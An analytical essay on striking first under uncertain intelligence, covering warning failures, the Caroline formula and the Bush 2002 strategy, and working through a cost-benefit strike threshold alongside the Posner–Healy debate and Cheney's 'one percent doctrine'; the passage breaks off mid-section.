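# Striking first on uncertain intelligence: error costs, false warnings and threat inflation

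## Deciding to use force before the threat is certain

Anticipatory force is armed force that a state uses against another state that has not yet attacked it. Governments that use it usually call it self-defence. They expect an attack and believe they will suffer less by striking first than by waiting. But when they decide to strike, the attack is only a forecast. Analysts base this forecast on satellite photographs, intercepted messages, informers' reports and guesses about what a foreign leader wants, and they may be wrong.

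In its simplest form, the decision has four possible outcomes. The government either strikes or waits, and the other state either would or would not have attacked.

| | The other state would have attacked | The other state would not have attacked |
|---|---|---|
| **Strike** | The strike forestalls the attack, at the price of a war | False alarm: a needless war |
| **Wait** | Missed threat: the attack comes | Peace continues |

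A false alarm, or false positive, is a strike on a state that would not have attacked. A missed threat, or false negative, occurs when a government dismisses or underestimates a real threat, waits, and is attacked. Stern and Wiener (2006), in *Precaution Against Terrorism*, observe that policies which make a catastrophic surprise attack less likely generally make a needless war more likely. Better evidence can reduce both errors. Without it, a government that strikes on weaker signs will miss fewer attacks but start more needless wars, and one that waits for stronger signs will do the reverse.

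The table leaves out several considerations. "Waiting" covers negotiation, sanctions, stronger defences and threats of retaliation, each of which changes the odds. A strike on a real attacker still kills people and can create new dangers, which Stern and Wiener call countervailing risks. A mistaken decision to wait is also easier to recognise than a mistaken strike, because everybody can see the attack that follows. After a strike, the expected attack does not come whether or not the other state ever planned one, so a government that struck needlessly can often keep claiming success. In Iraq, establishing that the weapons were not there took an occupation and a search that ended only in January 2005.

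### What an estimate contains

An intelligence estimate of a threat has to cover capability (what the other state could do), intent (what its leaders mean to do) and timing (when they would do it). Capability is the easiest to observe because it is physical. Aircraft sit on runways, enrichment plants need buildings and electricity, and an armoured division needs fuel depots to travel far. Intent is known only to a few people, who have strong reasons to hide it and can change their minds overnight. Timing may be impossible to discover because the leaders may not have set a date yet.

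Before Egypt attacked on 6 October 1973, Israel had counted on 48 hours of clear warning. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, recounts that Egypt had been acquiring Soviet fighters, surface-to-air missiles and anti-tank missiles since late 1972, and that Israel had abundant evidence of hostile preparations. But Egypt had also held a yearly exercise near the Suez Canal since the late 1960s, so troops massing there looked ordinary. About a week before the war, Egypt announced a call-up of reservists for that year's exercise, and on 4 October it said publicly that it had released 20,000 of them. Israeli commanders did not realize until 5 October that this was not an exercise, and they began a partial call-up of reserves on the morning of the 6th.

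In 1973, Israel misjudged even Egypt's capability to attack, because its assessment depended on a guess about Egypt's intent. Israel's head of military intelligence assumed that Egypt would start by bombing Israeli airfields, and he judged that the Egyptian air force would not be ready to do so before the winter. Egypt had dropped that plan and sent ground forces across the Suez Canal instead.

In other cases Copple describes, warning failed at different points. Before Pearl Harbor, it fell short on when and where Japan would attack. The US Navy issued a war warning on 27 November 1941, ten days before the attack, but its analysts in Hawaii expected Japan to hit British Malaya. American and British intelligence warned their governments three months before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, but the invasion surprised Germany and France because they did not believe that Vladimir Putin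 was serious. Russian troops were moving openly towards the border, and allied governments still disagreed about their purpose.

Copple concludes that military planners should stop counting on "unambiguous warning", the stage at which war is clearly days away, and should make plans that work with less certain warning. This is good advice for calling up reserves, which Israel did too late, because a false alarm then wastes money and working days. It applies poorly to a first strike, which a government cannot undo.

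The probability that an estimate assigns to an attack is also easy to confuse with the analyst's confidence in that probability, which depends on the amount and quality of the evidence. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of an attack within a year at 30 percent after reading years of intercepted cabinet discussions, and a colleague reaches the same figure from a single defector's story. The next report will probably change the first estimate very little, but it could move the second to 5 percent or to 80. High confidence also does not imply high probability, since an analyst can be highly confident that the chance of attack is one in twenty.

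Leaders should use probability, together with the consequences of acting or waiting, to decide whether to strike, and confidence to decide whether to hold off and learn more, if there is time. A minister who hears "high confidence" as "very likely" will misread the estimate. This mistake is common enough to appear in the professional literature, where Copple describes American agencies as grading the probability of conflict by high, moderate or low confidence.

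### Pre-emptive and preventive strikes

The two kinds of first strike also differ in what the government knows about the enemy's intent and timing. A pre-emptive strike is aimed at an attack that the government believes is about to happen, and a preventive strike at a danger it expects later. In *Preemption, Prevention, Prevarication*, Keller and Mitchell count Israel's 1967 strike on Egyptian forces massing in the Sinai as textbook pre-emption, and its 1981 bombing of Iraq's nuclear facility at Osiraq as preventive.

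In the pre-emptive case, the weapons exist and are within reach, and the expected date of attack is close. The remaining doubt is whether the other side has decided to attack or is bluffing, exercising, or preparing to be attacked itself. A preventive strike depends on more guesses. In an invented example, analysts give an 80 percent chance that a hostile state will finish its weapon, a 25 percent chance that its leaders would then decide to use it, and a 50 percent chance that nothing, such as a coup or a treaty, would intervene first. The chance of an attack is then 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 10 percent. Satellite photographs help mainly with the first estimate. If the analysts doubled their estimate of intent, the chance of an attack would rise to 20 percent, and no photograph could show that the new estimate was wrong.

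For this sort of reason, Stern and Wiener, drawing on the political scientist Robert Jervis, describe preventive war as more likely than pre-emptive war to be based on a false positive. There is also a serious case for acting early. By the time an attack is imminent, the weapon may be hidden, dispersed or already in flight, and bombing a running reactor can spread radioactive fallout that an earlier raid would have avoided. A panel commissioned by the UN Secretary-General acknowledged this case in its December 2004 report, but did not conclude that each state should be free to act early.

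### The legal baseline

The eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel, whom Stern and Wiener quote, allowed a nation to anticipate another's attack but not to act on "vague and doubtful suspicions", since it might then become the aggressor itself. Most later writers start from a formula that arose from the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that carried men and arms to a rebel force on Navy Island, on the Canadian side of the Niagara River. On the night of 29 December 1837 a British force crossed to the American shore, set the boat on fire and sent it down the river towards the falls. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, protested in a letter of April 1841, now in his *Diplomatic and Official Papers*. He wrote that Britain would have to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and also to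 show that its men had done nothing "unreasonable or excessive". A historian cited in *The Merits of the Case* finds three tests in the letter (necessity, imminence and proportionality), and scholars still disagree over whether the raid passed them. Lord Ashburton, replying for Britain in July 1842, accepted Webster's principle and argued that the facts met it because guns on Navy Island were already firing on people on the opposite shore. The classic rule for striking before an attack therefore comes from a case in which, by Britain's account, the attack had already begun.

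Lawyers disagree about whether the UN Charter of 1945 narrowed this right. Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers take the condition literally, so that a state must suffer an attack before it may respond. Others reply that this would forbid a state to stop an attack it can plainly see coming, and that "inherent" refers to the older right, which the Charter did not abolish. The 2004 panel accepted pre-emptive action against an imminent threat, but said states should take evidence of more distant dangers to the Security Council, which can authorise force under a different article. The dispute over Article 51 therefore concerns pre-emptive strikes, since neither the literal reading nor the *Caroline* formula permits a preventive strike by one state acting alone.

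### The American strategy of September 2002

A year after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush's administration proposed to move that line. It did so in the report on national security strategy that American law requires each president to send to Congress. Keller and Mitchell remark that the report usually passes unnoticed, but the 2002 edition did not. Its chapter on weapons of mass destruction, *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, starts from the traditional position that nations may act against an imminent danger, which jurists most often identified by a visible mobilisation of armies, navies and air forces. The administration argued that terrorists and "rogue states" would not mobilise visibly, but would rely on weapons that they could conceal, deliver covertly and use without warning. It concluded that the concept of imminence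 had to change, and that the greater the threat, the stronger the case for acting, "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack".

That clause is fairly modest, because it covers an enemy who has already decided to attack, when only the time and place are unknown. But in his signed introduction, Bush promised to act against emerging threats "before they are fully formed", when the enemy may still lack a weapon, a plan or a decision to attack. It is then uncertain whether any attack will come. The administration used the word "pre-emptive" for both situations. Keller and Mitchell think blurring the two helped it, because pre-emption had a respectable legal history while preventive war had a bad name.

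Stern and Wiener see the strategy as an application of the precautionary principle, a rule from environmental policy that scientific uncertainty does not excuse inaction against serious or irreversible harm. Stronger versions of the principle shift the burden of proof to the suspect, so a "rogue" state must show that it has no forbidden weapons, just as a manufacturer must show that a chemical is safe. This is very hard for a state to show, because a government that discloses some weapons invites the suspicion that it has more, and one that denies having any appears to be stonewalling.

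Commentators disagreed about how new Bush's policy was. The Arms Control Association reported that a senior official assured the press that "pre-emption is not a new concept". That is true of pre-emption in the strict sense, which means using force against an urgent, imminent threat. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bush and Preventive War* (2007) grants that every president had reserved that right, but adds that Bush went further by claiming a right to disarm a foe whose weapons could threaten America in the future. He had set out the idea in a speech at West Point in June 2002. Preventive force was not new either, and Brookings' *Preventive Force in US National Security Strategy* says the change was the decision to make it formal doctrine. Stating it formally also had consequences, and the Arms Control Association reported Senator John Kerry's warning in June 2002 that "if it applies for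 us, it applies for other nations too".

USINFO's *Bush Sends New National Security Strategy to Congress* (2002), a summary from the day of the strategy's release, described it as essentially abandoning deterrence. That goes too far, because the administration claimed only that the threat of retaliation alone was less likely to work against risk-taking leaders and would not work against terrorists who sought death. The chapter also said that the United States would not use force against every emerging threat, and that no nation should use pre-emption as a pretext for aggression. The administration promised better intelligence, common assessments with allies and measured force. These limits guard mainly against bad faith and clumsiness. An honest government with a mistaken estimate could observe nearly all of them and still start a needless war. Bush's introduction predicted that history would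 "judge harshly" those who saw the danger and failed to act, but it did not include a similar warning about acting on a danger that does not exist.

The Bush administration also did not specify how probable an attack must be to justify a strike, though Vice-President Dick Cheney's reported answer was one percent. John Yoo, a law professor who had served in Bush's Justice Department, proposed in 2004 to turn Article 51 into a cost-benefit test, weighing the probability and harm of an attack against the costs of preventing it. Such a test requires a threshold, estimates good enough to compare with it, and someone to make the comparison. The 2002 strategy left the comparison to the government that felt threatened, while the UN panel wanted the Security Council to decide whenever the danger was not imminent. Defenders of a strict imminence rule would rather not leave such an uncertain estimate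 to anyone's discretion.

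## How probable an attack must be before striking costs less than waiting

A cost-benefit test like Yoo's compares a government's expected loss from striking with its expected loss from waiting. It needs five estimates. Let p be the probability that the other state will attack if nobody stops it, and L the loss that attack would cause. Let C be the loss from the strike itself, which the government incurs whether or not the threat was real. Few strikes remove a danger completely, so let e be the share of L that a strike averts. Let q be the chance that a strike starts a war with a state that had no plan to attack, and assume for now that the provoked attack would also cause a loss of L.

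### The strike threshold

Each of the four outcomes then has a cost, in whatever unit the government chooses.

| | The other state would have attacked | The other state would not have attacked |
|---|---|---|
| **Strike** | C + (1 − e)L | C + qL |
| **Wait** | L | 0 |

Waiting costs pL on average. A government that strikes always pays C. If the threat was real, it also suffers the part of the attack that the strike failed to avert, and if the threat was not real, it runs the risk of having provoked one. Its expected cost is

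C + p(1 − e)L + (1 − p)qL

Striking is cheaper when this comes to less than pL. Collecting the terms in p on one side gives C + qL < p(e + q)L, so striking pays when

p > (C + qL) / ((e + q)L)

The right-hand side is the strike threshold. Suppose an attack would cost 1,000, and a strike would cost 20 and avert 80 percent of the loss. If the strike has no chance of provoking an attack (q = 0), the threshold is 20/800, or 2.5 percent. If it has a 5 percent chance (q = 0.05), the threshold is 70/850, or 8.2 percent. This five-point increase in q more than triples the threshold, and few governments could claim to know q to within five percentage points.

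On the same numbers, with q at 5 percent, a government that strikes on a false alarm loses 70, of which 20 is for the strike and 50 for the risk of a provoked war. If it misses a real threat, it loses 1,000 instead of 220, a difference of 780. It should therefore accept up to about eleven false alarms for every real attack it forestalls. A government with accurate estimates that struck whenever p was exactly 8.2 percent would be hitting a state with no plan to attack about eleven times in twelve. At the 2.5 percent threshold, it would be doing so 39 times in 40. People who favour a low threshold accept that most of the wars it produces will be needless, because they think the rare necessary one justifies the others.

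Officers who watch for attacks have to estimate p from a signal. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*, by Standley, Nuño and Sharpe of the US National Defense University, gives a rule for this. The officer estimates the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the signal is if an attack is real as if it is not, and acts only if that ratio exceeds a critical value. The critical value depends on the costs of the two errors and on how probable an attack was before the signal arrived. With the costs above and a prior chance of 1 percent, it is (0.99 × 70) / (0.01 × 780), so the signal would have to be about nine times as probable under a real attack. To simplify their analysis, Standley and colleagues assume that the detection system never misses an attack. That may be nearly true of a radar looking for missiles in flight, but nobody has a comparable instrument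 for detecting a foreign leader's intentions, as Israel found in 1973.

### Why an enormous loss is not enough

If q is zero, the threshold is C/(eL), which approaches zero as L grows. If the loss in the example were a million instead of 1,000, the government should strike on a one in 40,000 chance of attack. This reasoning underlies the idea that a terrible enough weapon justifies acting on very little evidence, and the one percent figure attributed to Cheney is an example of it. According to Just Security, an online forum on national security law, the Bush administration argued that international law allowed a first strike even where the probability of a future attack was "relatively low".

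If a strike can provoke an attack, L appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula, so its effect largely cancels. As L grows, the threshold falls toward q/(e + q). With q at 5 percent and e at 80 percent, the threshold never falls below about 5.9 percent, however destructive the attack would be. Raising L from 1,000 to a million lowers it only from 8.2 to 5.9 percent, because a more destructive enemy is also more dangerous to provoke.

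Supporters of early action can reasonably reply that if a strike comes before a weapon exists, the enemy cannot yet use it to retaliate, so the provoked attack would be smaller than the feared one. If it would do a tenth of the damage, the threshold in the original example falls from 8.2 to 3.1 percent. Determining how states respond to such strikes requires evidence from outside the formula.

C also probably rises with L. A state that could inflict a loss of a million probably has air defences, allies and a large army, so no one could disarm it at a C of only 20. If C were always 5 percent of L, the threshold would stay at 6.25 percent for any L, even with no risk of provocation.

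L is also a guess, because it concerns events with few precedents. Standley and colleagues faced this problem when they tried to estimate the expected deaths in a future war. They combined the records of 91 wars between states and 199 within states, from 1816 to 2007, and found that the data fitted a power law in which wars ten times as deadly were only about five times as rare. If that pattern continued indefinitely, each larger class of war would add more to the expected loss than the one below it, and the total would be infinite. They rejected the power law for this reason and chose a curve that falls faster at the top. An infinite average does not by itself rule out a distribution, and real losses cannot exceed the number of people alive. But the two curves gave very different expected losses, even though they fitted most of the recorded wars about equally well and differed mainly over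 catastrophes larger than any on record.

### What waiting is worth

The threshold compares striking now with never striking, but governments rarely face that choice. A government can usually wait a month, find out more and then decide. It loses this option once it strikes or is attacked.

Suppose p is 30 percent, L is 1,000, C is 100, e is 80 percent and q is zero. The threshold is 12.5 percent, well below p. Striking now has an expected cost of 100 plus 0.3 × 200, or 160, compared with 300 for never striking. Suppose the government can also send inspectors, who will give the right answer 90 percent of the time whether or not the threat is real, and will strike only if they report a threat. Let h be the chance that a real threat leads to an attack before the inspectors report.

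If the threat is real, the attack comes during the wait with probability h, at a cost of 1,000. If it does not come in time, the inspectors detect the threat nine times in ten and the government strikes, which costs 100 plus the 200 that the strike fails to avert. One time in ten they miss it, and the government loses 1,000. These two cases average 370. If the threat is not real, the inspectors raise a false alarm one time in ten and the government wastes 100, an average of 10. The expected cost of waiting is therefore

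0.3 × [1000h + 370(1 − h)] + 0.7 × 10 = 118 + 189h

If there is no chance of an attack during the inspection, waiting costs 118, which is 42 less than striking at once. The two costs are equal when h, the chance that a real attacker moves first during the inspection, is 42/189, or about 22 percent. So a government that puts the chance of attack at more than twice the strike threshold should still wait, unless h is above 22 percent. If a mistaken strike also had a 5 percent chance of provoking a war, waiting would cost less until h reached about 39 percent.

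In this calculation, an attack is imminent when h is so high that an inspection, or any other measure, would probably finish too late to help. That depends on how quickly the enemy can act and how quickly the government can learn, and both can change. The Federalist Society's *2026 Mike Lewis Memorial Forum*, with Yoo among the speakers, noted that the imminence standard dates from the age of nineteenth-century naval vessels and asked how it should apply to missiles and cyberattacks. Faster weapons raise h once they are ready to use. But a missile that takes half an hour to arrive may take ten years to develop, and during that time h for a month-long inspection could be close to zero.

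Inspection is worth nothing unless it is accurate enough to change the decision. If the inspectors were right only 70 percent of the time, a clean report would lower the chance of attack from 30 percent to about 15.5 percent, which is still above the 12.5 percent threshold, so the government would strike whatever they reported. In this example, they need to be right more than 75 percent of the time. The calculation also leaves out the cost of inspection, and keeping an army ready on a foreign border for months is expensive. If that cost more than 42, the advantage of waiting would disappear.

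Waiting can be the worse choice even when no attack is near, because the target may become harder to hit. Suppose that by the time the inspectors report, the enemy has moved its weapons programme under a mountain, and a strike would avert only half the loss. Waiting then costs at least 199, even if h is zero, while striking now costs 160. For waiting to cost less, a later strike would have to avert at least 64 percent of the loss. A strict imminence rule would therefore forbid the early strike even though it would cost less than waiting. But a government that claims its window is closing is relying on one more forecast.

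### The case for calculating

In the blog post *Preventive War*, Richard Posner (2004), a federal appeals judge, asked whether imminence should be an absolute condition of going to war and answered, "Analytically, the answer is no." He argued that a rational decision should compare the costs and benefits to the nation. If a threat is further in the future, people may give its costs less weight, though he was unsure that this applied to losses other than money. Such a threat is also harder to estimate, and he acknowledged that the failure to find weapons in Iraq illustrated this well. He did not consider this uncertainty a compelling argument against preventive war, since any attack that has not happened yet has a probability below one.

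The sociologist Kieran Healy quotes Posner's numerical example in a mocking reply, *Posner and Becker Comedy Gold* (2004). An adversary has a 50 percent chance of attacking after finishing a military build-up, and the attack would cost the victim 100, so the expected loss is 50. Spending 15 on defence would reduce the expected loss to 20, for a total of 35. A preventive strike today would cost 5 and rule out the attack. Since 5 is less than 35, Posner concluded that the war was "cost-justified".

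Here e is 1 and q is zero, so the threshold against doing nothing is 5 percent. Posner's 50 percent is ten times that, so his conclusion would hold even with a large error in the probability of attack. It is much more sensitive to his assumptions about the strike. If the war cost seven times what the planners expected, it would be no better than defence. If it cost only the planned 5 but averted half the loss and had a 20 percent chance of provoking a state that would not have attacked, the total would be 40, and defence would be better. A commenter on Healy's post, dsquared, added that war is irreversible, so its cost should include the lost chance to fight the same war later on better terms. Finance textbooks call this option value, and the inspection example measures it.

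Some of the mockery missed Posner's point. He had offered the numbers as an illustration, and an example with invented inputs can show that a preventive war might be worth fighting in some circumstances, which is enough to refute the claim that preventive war can never be rational. The Agoraphilia blog post *becker late than never* (2004) agreed with him on that point, because waiting for the enemy to strike can sometimes do too much harm, but noted that it was "a far cry" from justifying the war in Iraq. To defend a particular war, a government would have to show that its own figures resemble Posner's.

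Posner's historical case was the German reoccupation of the Rhineland in March 1936, when Hitler sent troops into a zone that the Treaty of Versailles had demilitarised. New America's *Remembering the Rhineland* recounts that France's foreign minister, Pierre-Étienne Flandin, called for "urgent, brutal, decisive measures". The example is especially favourable to defenders of preventive war because everyone now knows how large L was. In *Consequentialism for beginners*, the economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2004), replied that an invasion could easily have failed, since Germans and many others thought the treaty grossly unfair, and that what people knew about Hitler in 1936 could not have justified it. He also noted that many dangers for which people once proposed a first strike have ended peacefully. Those cases rarely appear in arguments for preventive war, and a government in a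 crisis cannot tell whether the danger it faces will also end peacefully.

John Q agrees with Posner that consequences should decide the matter, but objects that people misjudge them in two predictable ways. They think foreigners are more malicious and less rational than they are, which makes p too high, and they overrate their own competence, which makes e too high and C too low. The second bias can make the threshold look much lower than it is. In the example with a threshold of 8.2 percent, if the strike averts 40 percent of the loss instead of 80, and costs 100 instead of 20, the true threshold is 33 percent. A government that correctly put the chance of attack at 20 percent could therefore still start a war that cost more than it was worth.

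Eve Garrard, commenting on his post, replied that overconfidence also affects decisions not to fight, and mentioned Rwanda and Darfur. In a follow-up, *Incompleteness and the precautionary principle* (2004), John Q accepted that ignorance affects both choices but said the symmetry was only apparent. The inspection example suggests one reason to agree with him, at least where h is low. A government that wrongly decides to wait can often correct the mistake next month, though Garrard's examples show that sometimes it cannot.

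Eric Posner (Richard's son) and Alan Sykes made a more limited proposal. *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum* (2005) models how governments choose whether to attack a "rogue" state, and concludes that self-defence could in some circumstances rightly extend beyond imminent threats. This would keep the general prohibition on force but widen the exception for self-defence. Limiting the wider exception to rogue states makes sense if threats of retaliation don't restrain those states and so don't lower p. But somebody has to decide which states qualify, and if a government calls a state a rogue because it already fears an attack, the label adds no evidence about p.

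### Yoo's reading of self-defence

Yoo went further and treated the calculation as a legal standard. In *Using Force* (2004), he argued that lawyers had taken the imminence requirement from criminal law, where it makes sense, and wrongly applied it to relations between states. He wanted a more flexible standard that put less weight on timing. In *Judge Silberman and International Law* (2023), he writes that criminal law is meant to reduce violence to zero, with narrow exceptions. He thinks international law should work more like economic regulation, permitting the amount of armed conflict that prevents still greater harm. His examples of beneficial force include Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's nuclear programme and the 1991 Gulf War.

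He compares his test to Judge Learned Hand's 1947 rule for negligence, under which a person is careless if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm. Hand's rule is the strike threshold with e equal to 1 and q equal to zero, meaning that the precaution always works and never causes the accident it was meant to prevent. A guard on a factory machine comes close to meeting those conditions, but a war does not, so applying Hand's reasoning to war would require adding e and q to his formula.

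Yoo also argues that limiting imminence to a matter of time made no sense. He reads it as a probability approaching 100 percent, which governments should then weigh against the magnitude of the attack. A state facing a nuclear attack could therefore use force earlier than one facing a small border incursion. He is right to include magnitude, since a larger L lowers the threshold, within the limits already described. But his redefinition omits h, so it treats threats with the same p and L alike. Two such threats can call for opposite decisions if one could materialise tomorrow and the other leaves a year for inspection.

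Yoo's favourite illustration of this calculation is President Kennedy's 1962 blockade of Cuba, because Kennedy used force before the Soviet missiles there were an immediate danger. Kennedy could have bombed the missile sites but chose a blockade, which was less destructive, could be tightened or lifted, and left time for the bargain under which the Soviet Union removed the missiles. The blockade supports Yoo's claim that force short of war can be worthwhile before an attack is imminent, but it also shows why a government should be slow to choose an option it cannot reverse.

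An article published by the Hoover Institution offers another version of the test, which comes closer to including time. It requires "necessity", which depends on the magnitude of the threat, its likelihood if nobody acts, whether alternatives to force have run out, and whether the action fits the UN Charter and other agreements. Asking about alternatives takes account of the value of waiting. But none of the four factors deals directly with whether the strike will work or what it may provoke, so a government could satisfy them all and still make matters worse. Such elastic standards worry even sympathetic readers. The Claremont Review of Books' *A review of Point of Attack*, Yoo's later book on preventive war, accepts his view that the Charter is a poor guide to the use of force, but observes that his argument is broad enough to justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq and any later action there.

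### An invasion from the moon

The Medium Lobster, a character on the satirical site Fafblog, applied the method in Posner's post to an attack by moon men. *Invading the Moon* (Healy 2004) reproduces the calculation. The Lobster puts the probability of an attack at 5 × 10⁻⁹, or one in 200 million, and the loss, which includes human extinction and the end of all life on Earth, at 3 × 10¹². He multiplies these to get an expected cost of 1,500, though the correct product is 15,000. Striking first would cost 1,000, made up of 200 for using up the Earth's nuclear weapons and 800 for the falling wreckage. Since this is less than the expected cost of an attack, the Lobster concludes that the only rational course is to annihilate the moon first.

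Nobody can prove that the chance of a particular disaster is exactly zero, and anyone who wants a strike can imagine a loss large enough to outweigh any chance above zero. The side with the most frightening story then wins, and evidence hardly matters. A defender of cost-benefit analysis can rightly answer that the probability is made up and that bad inputs discredit any method, but this does not solve the problem.

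The joke leaves out q, which here is the chance that blowing up the moon causes a disaster as bad as the invasion. A commenter under Healy's post raised the effect on the tides. If q is greater than about one in 214 million, leaving the moon alone has the lower expected loss. The decision then depends on which of two tiny probabilities is larger, and no evidence could settle that. The same difficulty can arise with real states when p and q are both guesses of about 1 percent, because a large L also multiplies any error in the guesses. If intelligence can establish that p is 40 percent and q is below 5 percent, an error of a few points in either will not change the answer.

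Healy pointed out that Posner had examined disasters of roughly this kind in his book *Catastrophe*, including runaway nanotechnology, superintelligent robots and a particle accelerator accident. Posner had conceded in the book that putting a price on extremely unlikely disasters was essentially arbitrary without good evidence of their likelihood. Healy objected to his admitting this and then carrying on with the calculation. A year later, in *Posner forgets himself again*, Healy (2005) contrasted the figures Posner had given confidently in 2004 with his new position that a danger nobody could quantify might, for all anyone knew, be great. If nobody can quantify p, nobody can show that it exceeds a threshold, and "better safe than sorry" does not help when the strike is also dangerous.

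None of this gives a minister another way to decide. As one commenter told Healy, cost-benefit analysis "is a lot easier to criticize than to replace". Someone who refuses to write down p, e and q still has to act as if they had some value. Writing them down at least lets other people see which estimate the case for war depends on, and ask what would happen if it were wrong. Healy's more fundamental complaint was that such sums work best once people have settled what counts as a cost and who bears it. He quoted the economist Abba Lerner's remark that "an economic transaction is a solved political problem". A decision to invade another country is very far from solved in that sense.

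### Whose losses count

Posner counted costs and benefits "to the nation", which leaves out those to everyone else. The law professor Kenneth Anderson found this omission serious even for someone who cares only about consequences. In *Clauswitz and the ghost in the machine of war*, Anderson (2004) asked whether the doctrine concerned the consequences for everyone or only for one's own side. Most of the people killed in a first strike may belong to the other side, even if the threat was a false alarm and their government was never going to attack.

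The threshold depends heavily on whose losses the attacker counts. In the example where C is 20, L is 1,000, e is 80 percent and q is 5 percent, the threshold is 8.2 percent. If the strike would also cost the target's population 100, adding this to C raises the threshold to 20 percent. A government that put the chance of attack at 15 percent would therefore strike if it counted only its own losses, but not if it also counted the target population's.

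Counting everybody's losses can also favour a strike, because an early strike might spare the target's own people some of the losses they would suffer if their country attacked later. Suppose they would lose 500 in the later war. L is then 1,500 for the two sides together, and the threshold falls back to about 15 percent. That is still nearly twice the threshold when only the attacker's losses counted, but whether counting everybody's losses raises or lowers the threshold depends on the facts of the case. This is the serious part of Yoo's appeal to "global welfare", since a short war in 1936 might have saved German lives along with French and Polish ones.

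If global welfare is the standard, though, harm to the target's civilians must count in full. It is not clear that Yoo always counts it. *Using Force* proposed weighing costs and benefits to the stability of the international system, which it described as a public good that the United States and its allies provide. A strike could leave that system stable and still kill many people in the target state. Yoo's comparison with negligence has the same weakness, because a factory owner pays for the guard he fits to a machine, whereas a first strike is a precaution whose harm falls largely on another country.

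Some writers would keep the calculation but add the people it leaves out. *After Iran, international law no longer fits reality*, a Washington Post article critical of the existing law, lists risks to civilians among the things a new test should weigh. *Just Strike*, a guide to pre-emption by Huntsman, a US Air Force major, builds on the philosopher Seth Lazar's "rights-based expected utility", which takes people's rights into account when weighing uncertain outcomes. That would matter most for false alarms. Killing soldiers who are about to attack may take as many lives as killing conscripts who were going to stay in their barracks, but many people would say that only the conscripts had a right not to be killed.

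Chris Bertram, a philosopher who commented on Healy's first post, thought that counting only national costs was a recipe for aggressive war. By that principle, a nation of fanatics who cared little for their own survival could justify a nuclear attack on the United States, because they would count C as very small. Posner could reply that he was describing how a rational government decides, and that governments do put their own people first, but that doesn't give anyone else a reason to accept the result. Stanford CIS's *Becker/Posner Forget the Golden Rule* (2004) argues that a legal rule letting each state judge its own danger, with no later review, would apply to adversaries as well, and would allow Iran to attack the United States on its own estimate that an American attack was coming.

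## The one percent doctrine

The journalist Ron Suskind attributes the one percent figure to Cheney in his 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine*. In November 2001, the CIA director, George Tenet, told Cheney and the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, that Osama bin Laden and his deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, had met a Pakistani nuclear scientist in Kandahar, Afghanistan, a few weeks before the attacks of 11 September. According to an extract in Time, Cheney called this a "low-probability, high-impact event" and said that the United States had to deal with it "in a way we haven't yet defined".

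Cheney had defined the doctrine by the end of the briefing. In the passage that Suskind read aloud on PBS NewsHour, Cheney says that if there is a 1 percent chance that Pakistani scientists are helping al-Qaeda develop a nuclear bomb, the government must treat it "as a certainty, in terms of our response". He adds, "It's not about our analysis or finding a preponderance of evidence."

Other accounts support the background to the story. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, reviewing a book by Cass Sunstein in the London Review of Books in 2008, identifies the scientist as Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a founding member of Umma Tameer-e-Nau. A Libyan informant had told the CIA that the group once offered to help Libya build nuclear weapons. According to Tenet's memoir, as reported by the Washington Times (2007), Bush told Vladimir Putin about the group shortly after 11 September and asked him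 "point blank" whether Russia could account for all its nuclear material.

Cheney's exact words are less certain. Suskind was not at the briefing, and he published the quotation more than four years later. *The One Percent Doctrine*, a Washington Monthly post about the book, observed that Suskind tells the story from the point of view of Tenet and other senior CIA managers, who were then fighting the White House over who should take the blame for its failures. They might have had reason to remember Cheney as careless about evidence. Suskind told The American Prospect that he had no allegiance to Tenet or the agency, though he thought others were blaming the CIA for everything "right down to mortgage interest rates".

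The remark Suskind quotes is also narrower than the doctrine, because Cheney was talking about one report on one group of scientists. Suskind generalised this to any 1 percent chance of "the unimaginable coming true". Cheney's 1 percent was the chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda, which is higher than the chance of a nuclear attack. Benjamin Friedman, then a doctoral student in political science at MIT, points out in *The Terrible 'Ifs'* (2008) that terrorists who wanted to make a nuclear weapon would still have to find, buy and smuggle the material. If the scientists' help led to an attack one time in ten, the chance of an attack would be 0.1 percent. Most commentators ignore this difference and discuss a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, as the examples below do.

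People have taken the doctrine to mean that a government should act on a low-probability threat, that it should respond to a 1 percent danger as forcefully as to a certain one, or that it should stop basing its decisions on analysis. These claims need to be judged separately, because the first is often right.

### A low threshold for action

Stern and Wiener give the arithmetic behind the case for a low threshold. If an attack has a 1 percent chance of happening in any year and would kill 500,000 people, it causes an expected 5,000 deaths a year, more than the toll of 11 September. A measure that halved the chance would save an expected 2,500 lives a year. They value an American life at $6.5 million, so the measure would be worth about $16 billion a year, enough to justify hiring a great many guards and detectives.

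Critics of the doctrine accept that unlikely threats can justify precautions. The mathematician John Allen Paulos (2006), in *Who's Counting*, notes that doctors routinely vaccinate people against diseases they have far less than a 1 percent chance of catching. Friedman agrees that a small chance of catastrophe can justify expensive defences. Cheney's impatience with a "preponderance of evidence" also makes sense for such precautions. In American civil courts, the phrase means that a claim is more likely true than false. An agency that applied this standard before questioning a scientist or guarding a reactor would ignore a 40 percent chance of a nuclear attack.

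But the right threshold varies with the cost of the response. Bush had almost nothing to lose by asking Putin his question, so he would have been right to ask it on a suspicion of much less than 1 percent. With the earlier figures for a military strike, where L is 1,000 and the strike averts 80 percent of the loss, the threshold falls to 1 percent only if the strike costs no more than 8 and has no chance of provoking anyone. At a cost of 20, the threshold was already 2.5 percent.

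### Treating one percent as certain

Taken literally, Cheney's words mean that a government should respond to a 1 percent chance of attack as it would to a certain attack. On the same figures, a strike on a state that is certain to attack averts a loss of 800. If the chance of attack is 1 percent, the strike averts an expected loss of 8. A government that treated the 1 percent as a certainty would therefore accept losses of up to 800 to avert an expected loss of 8.

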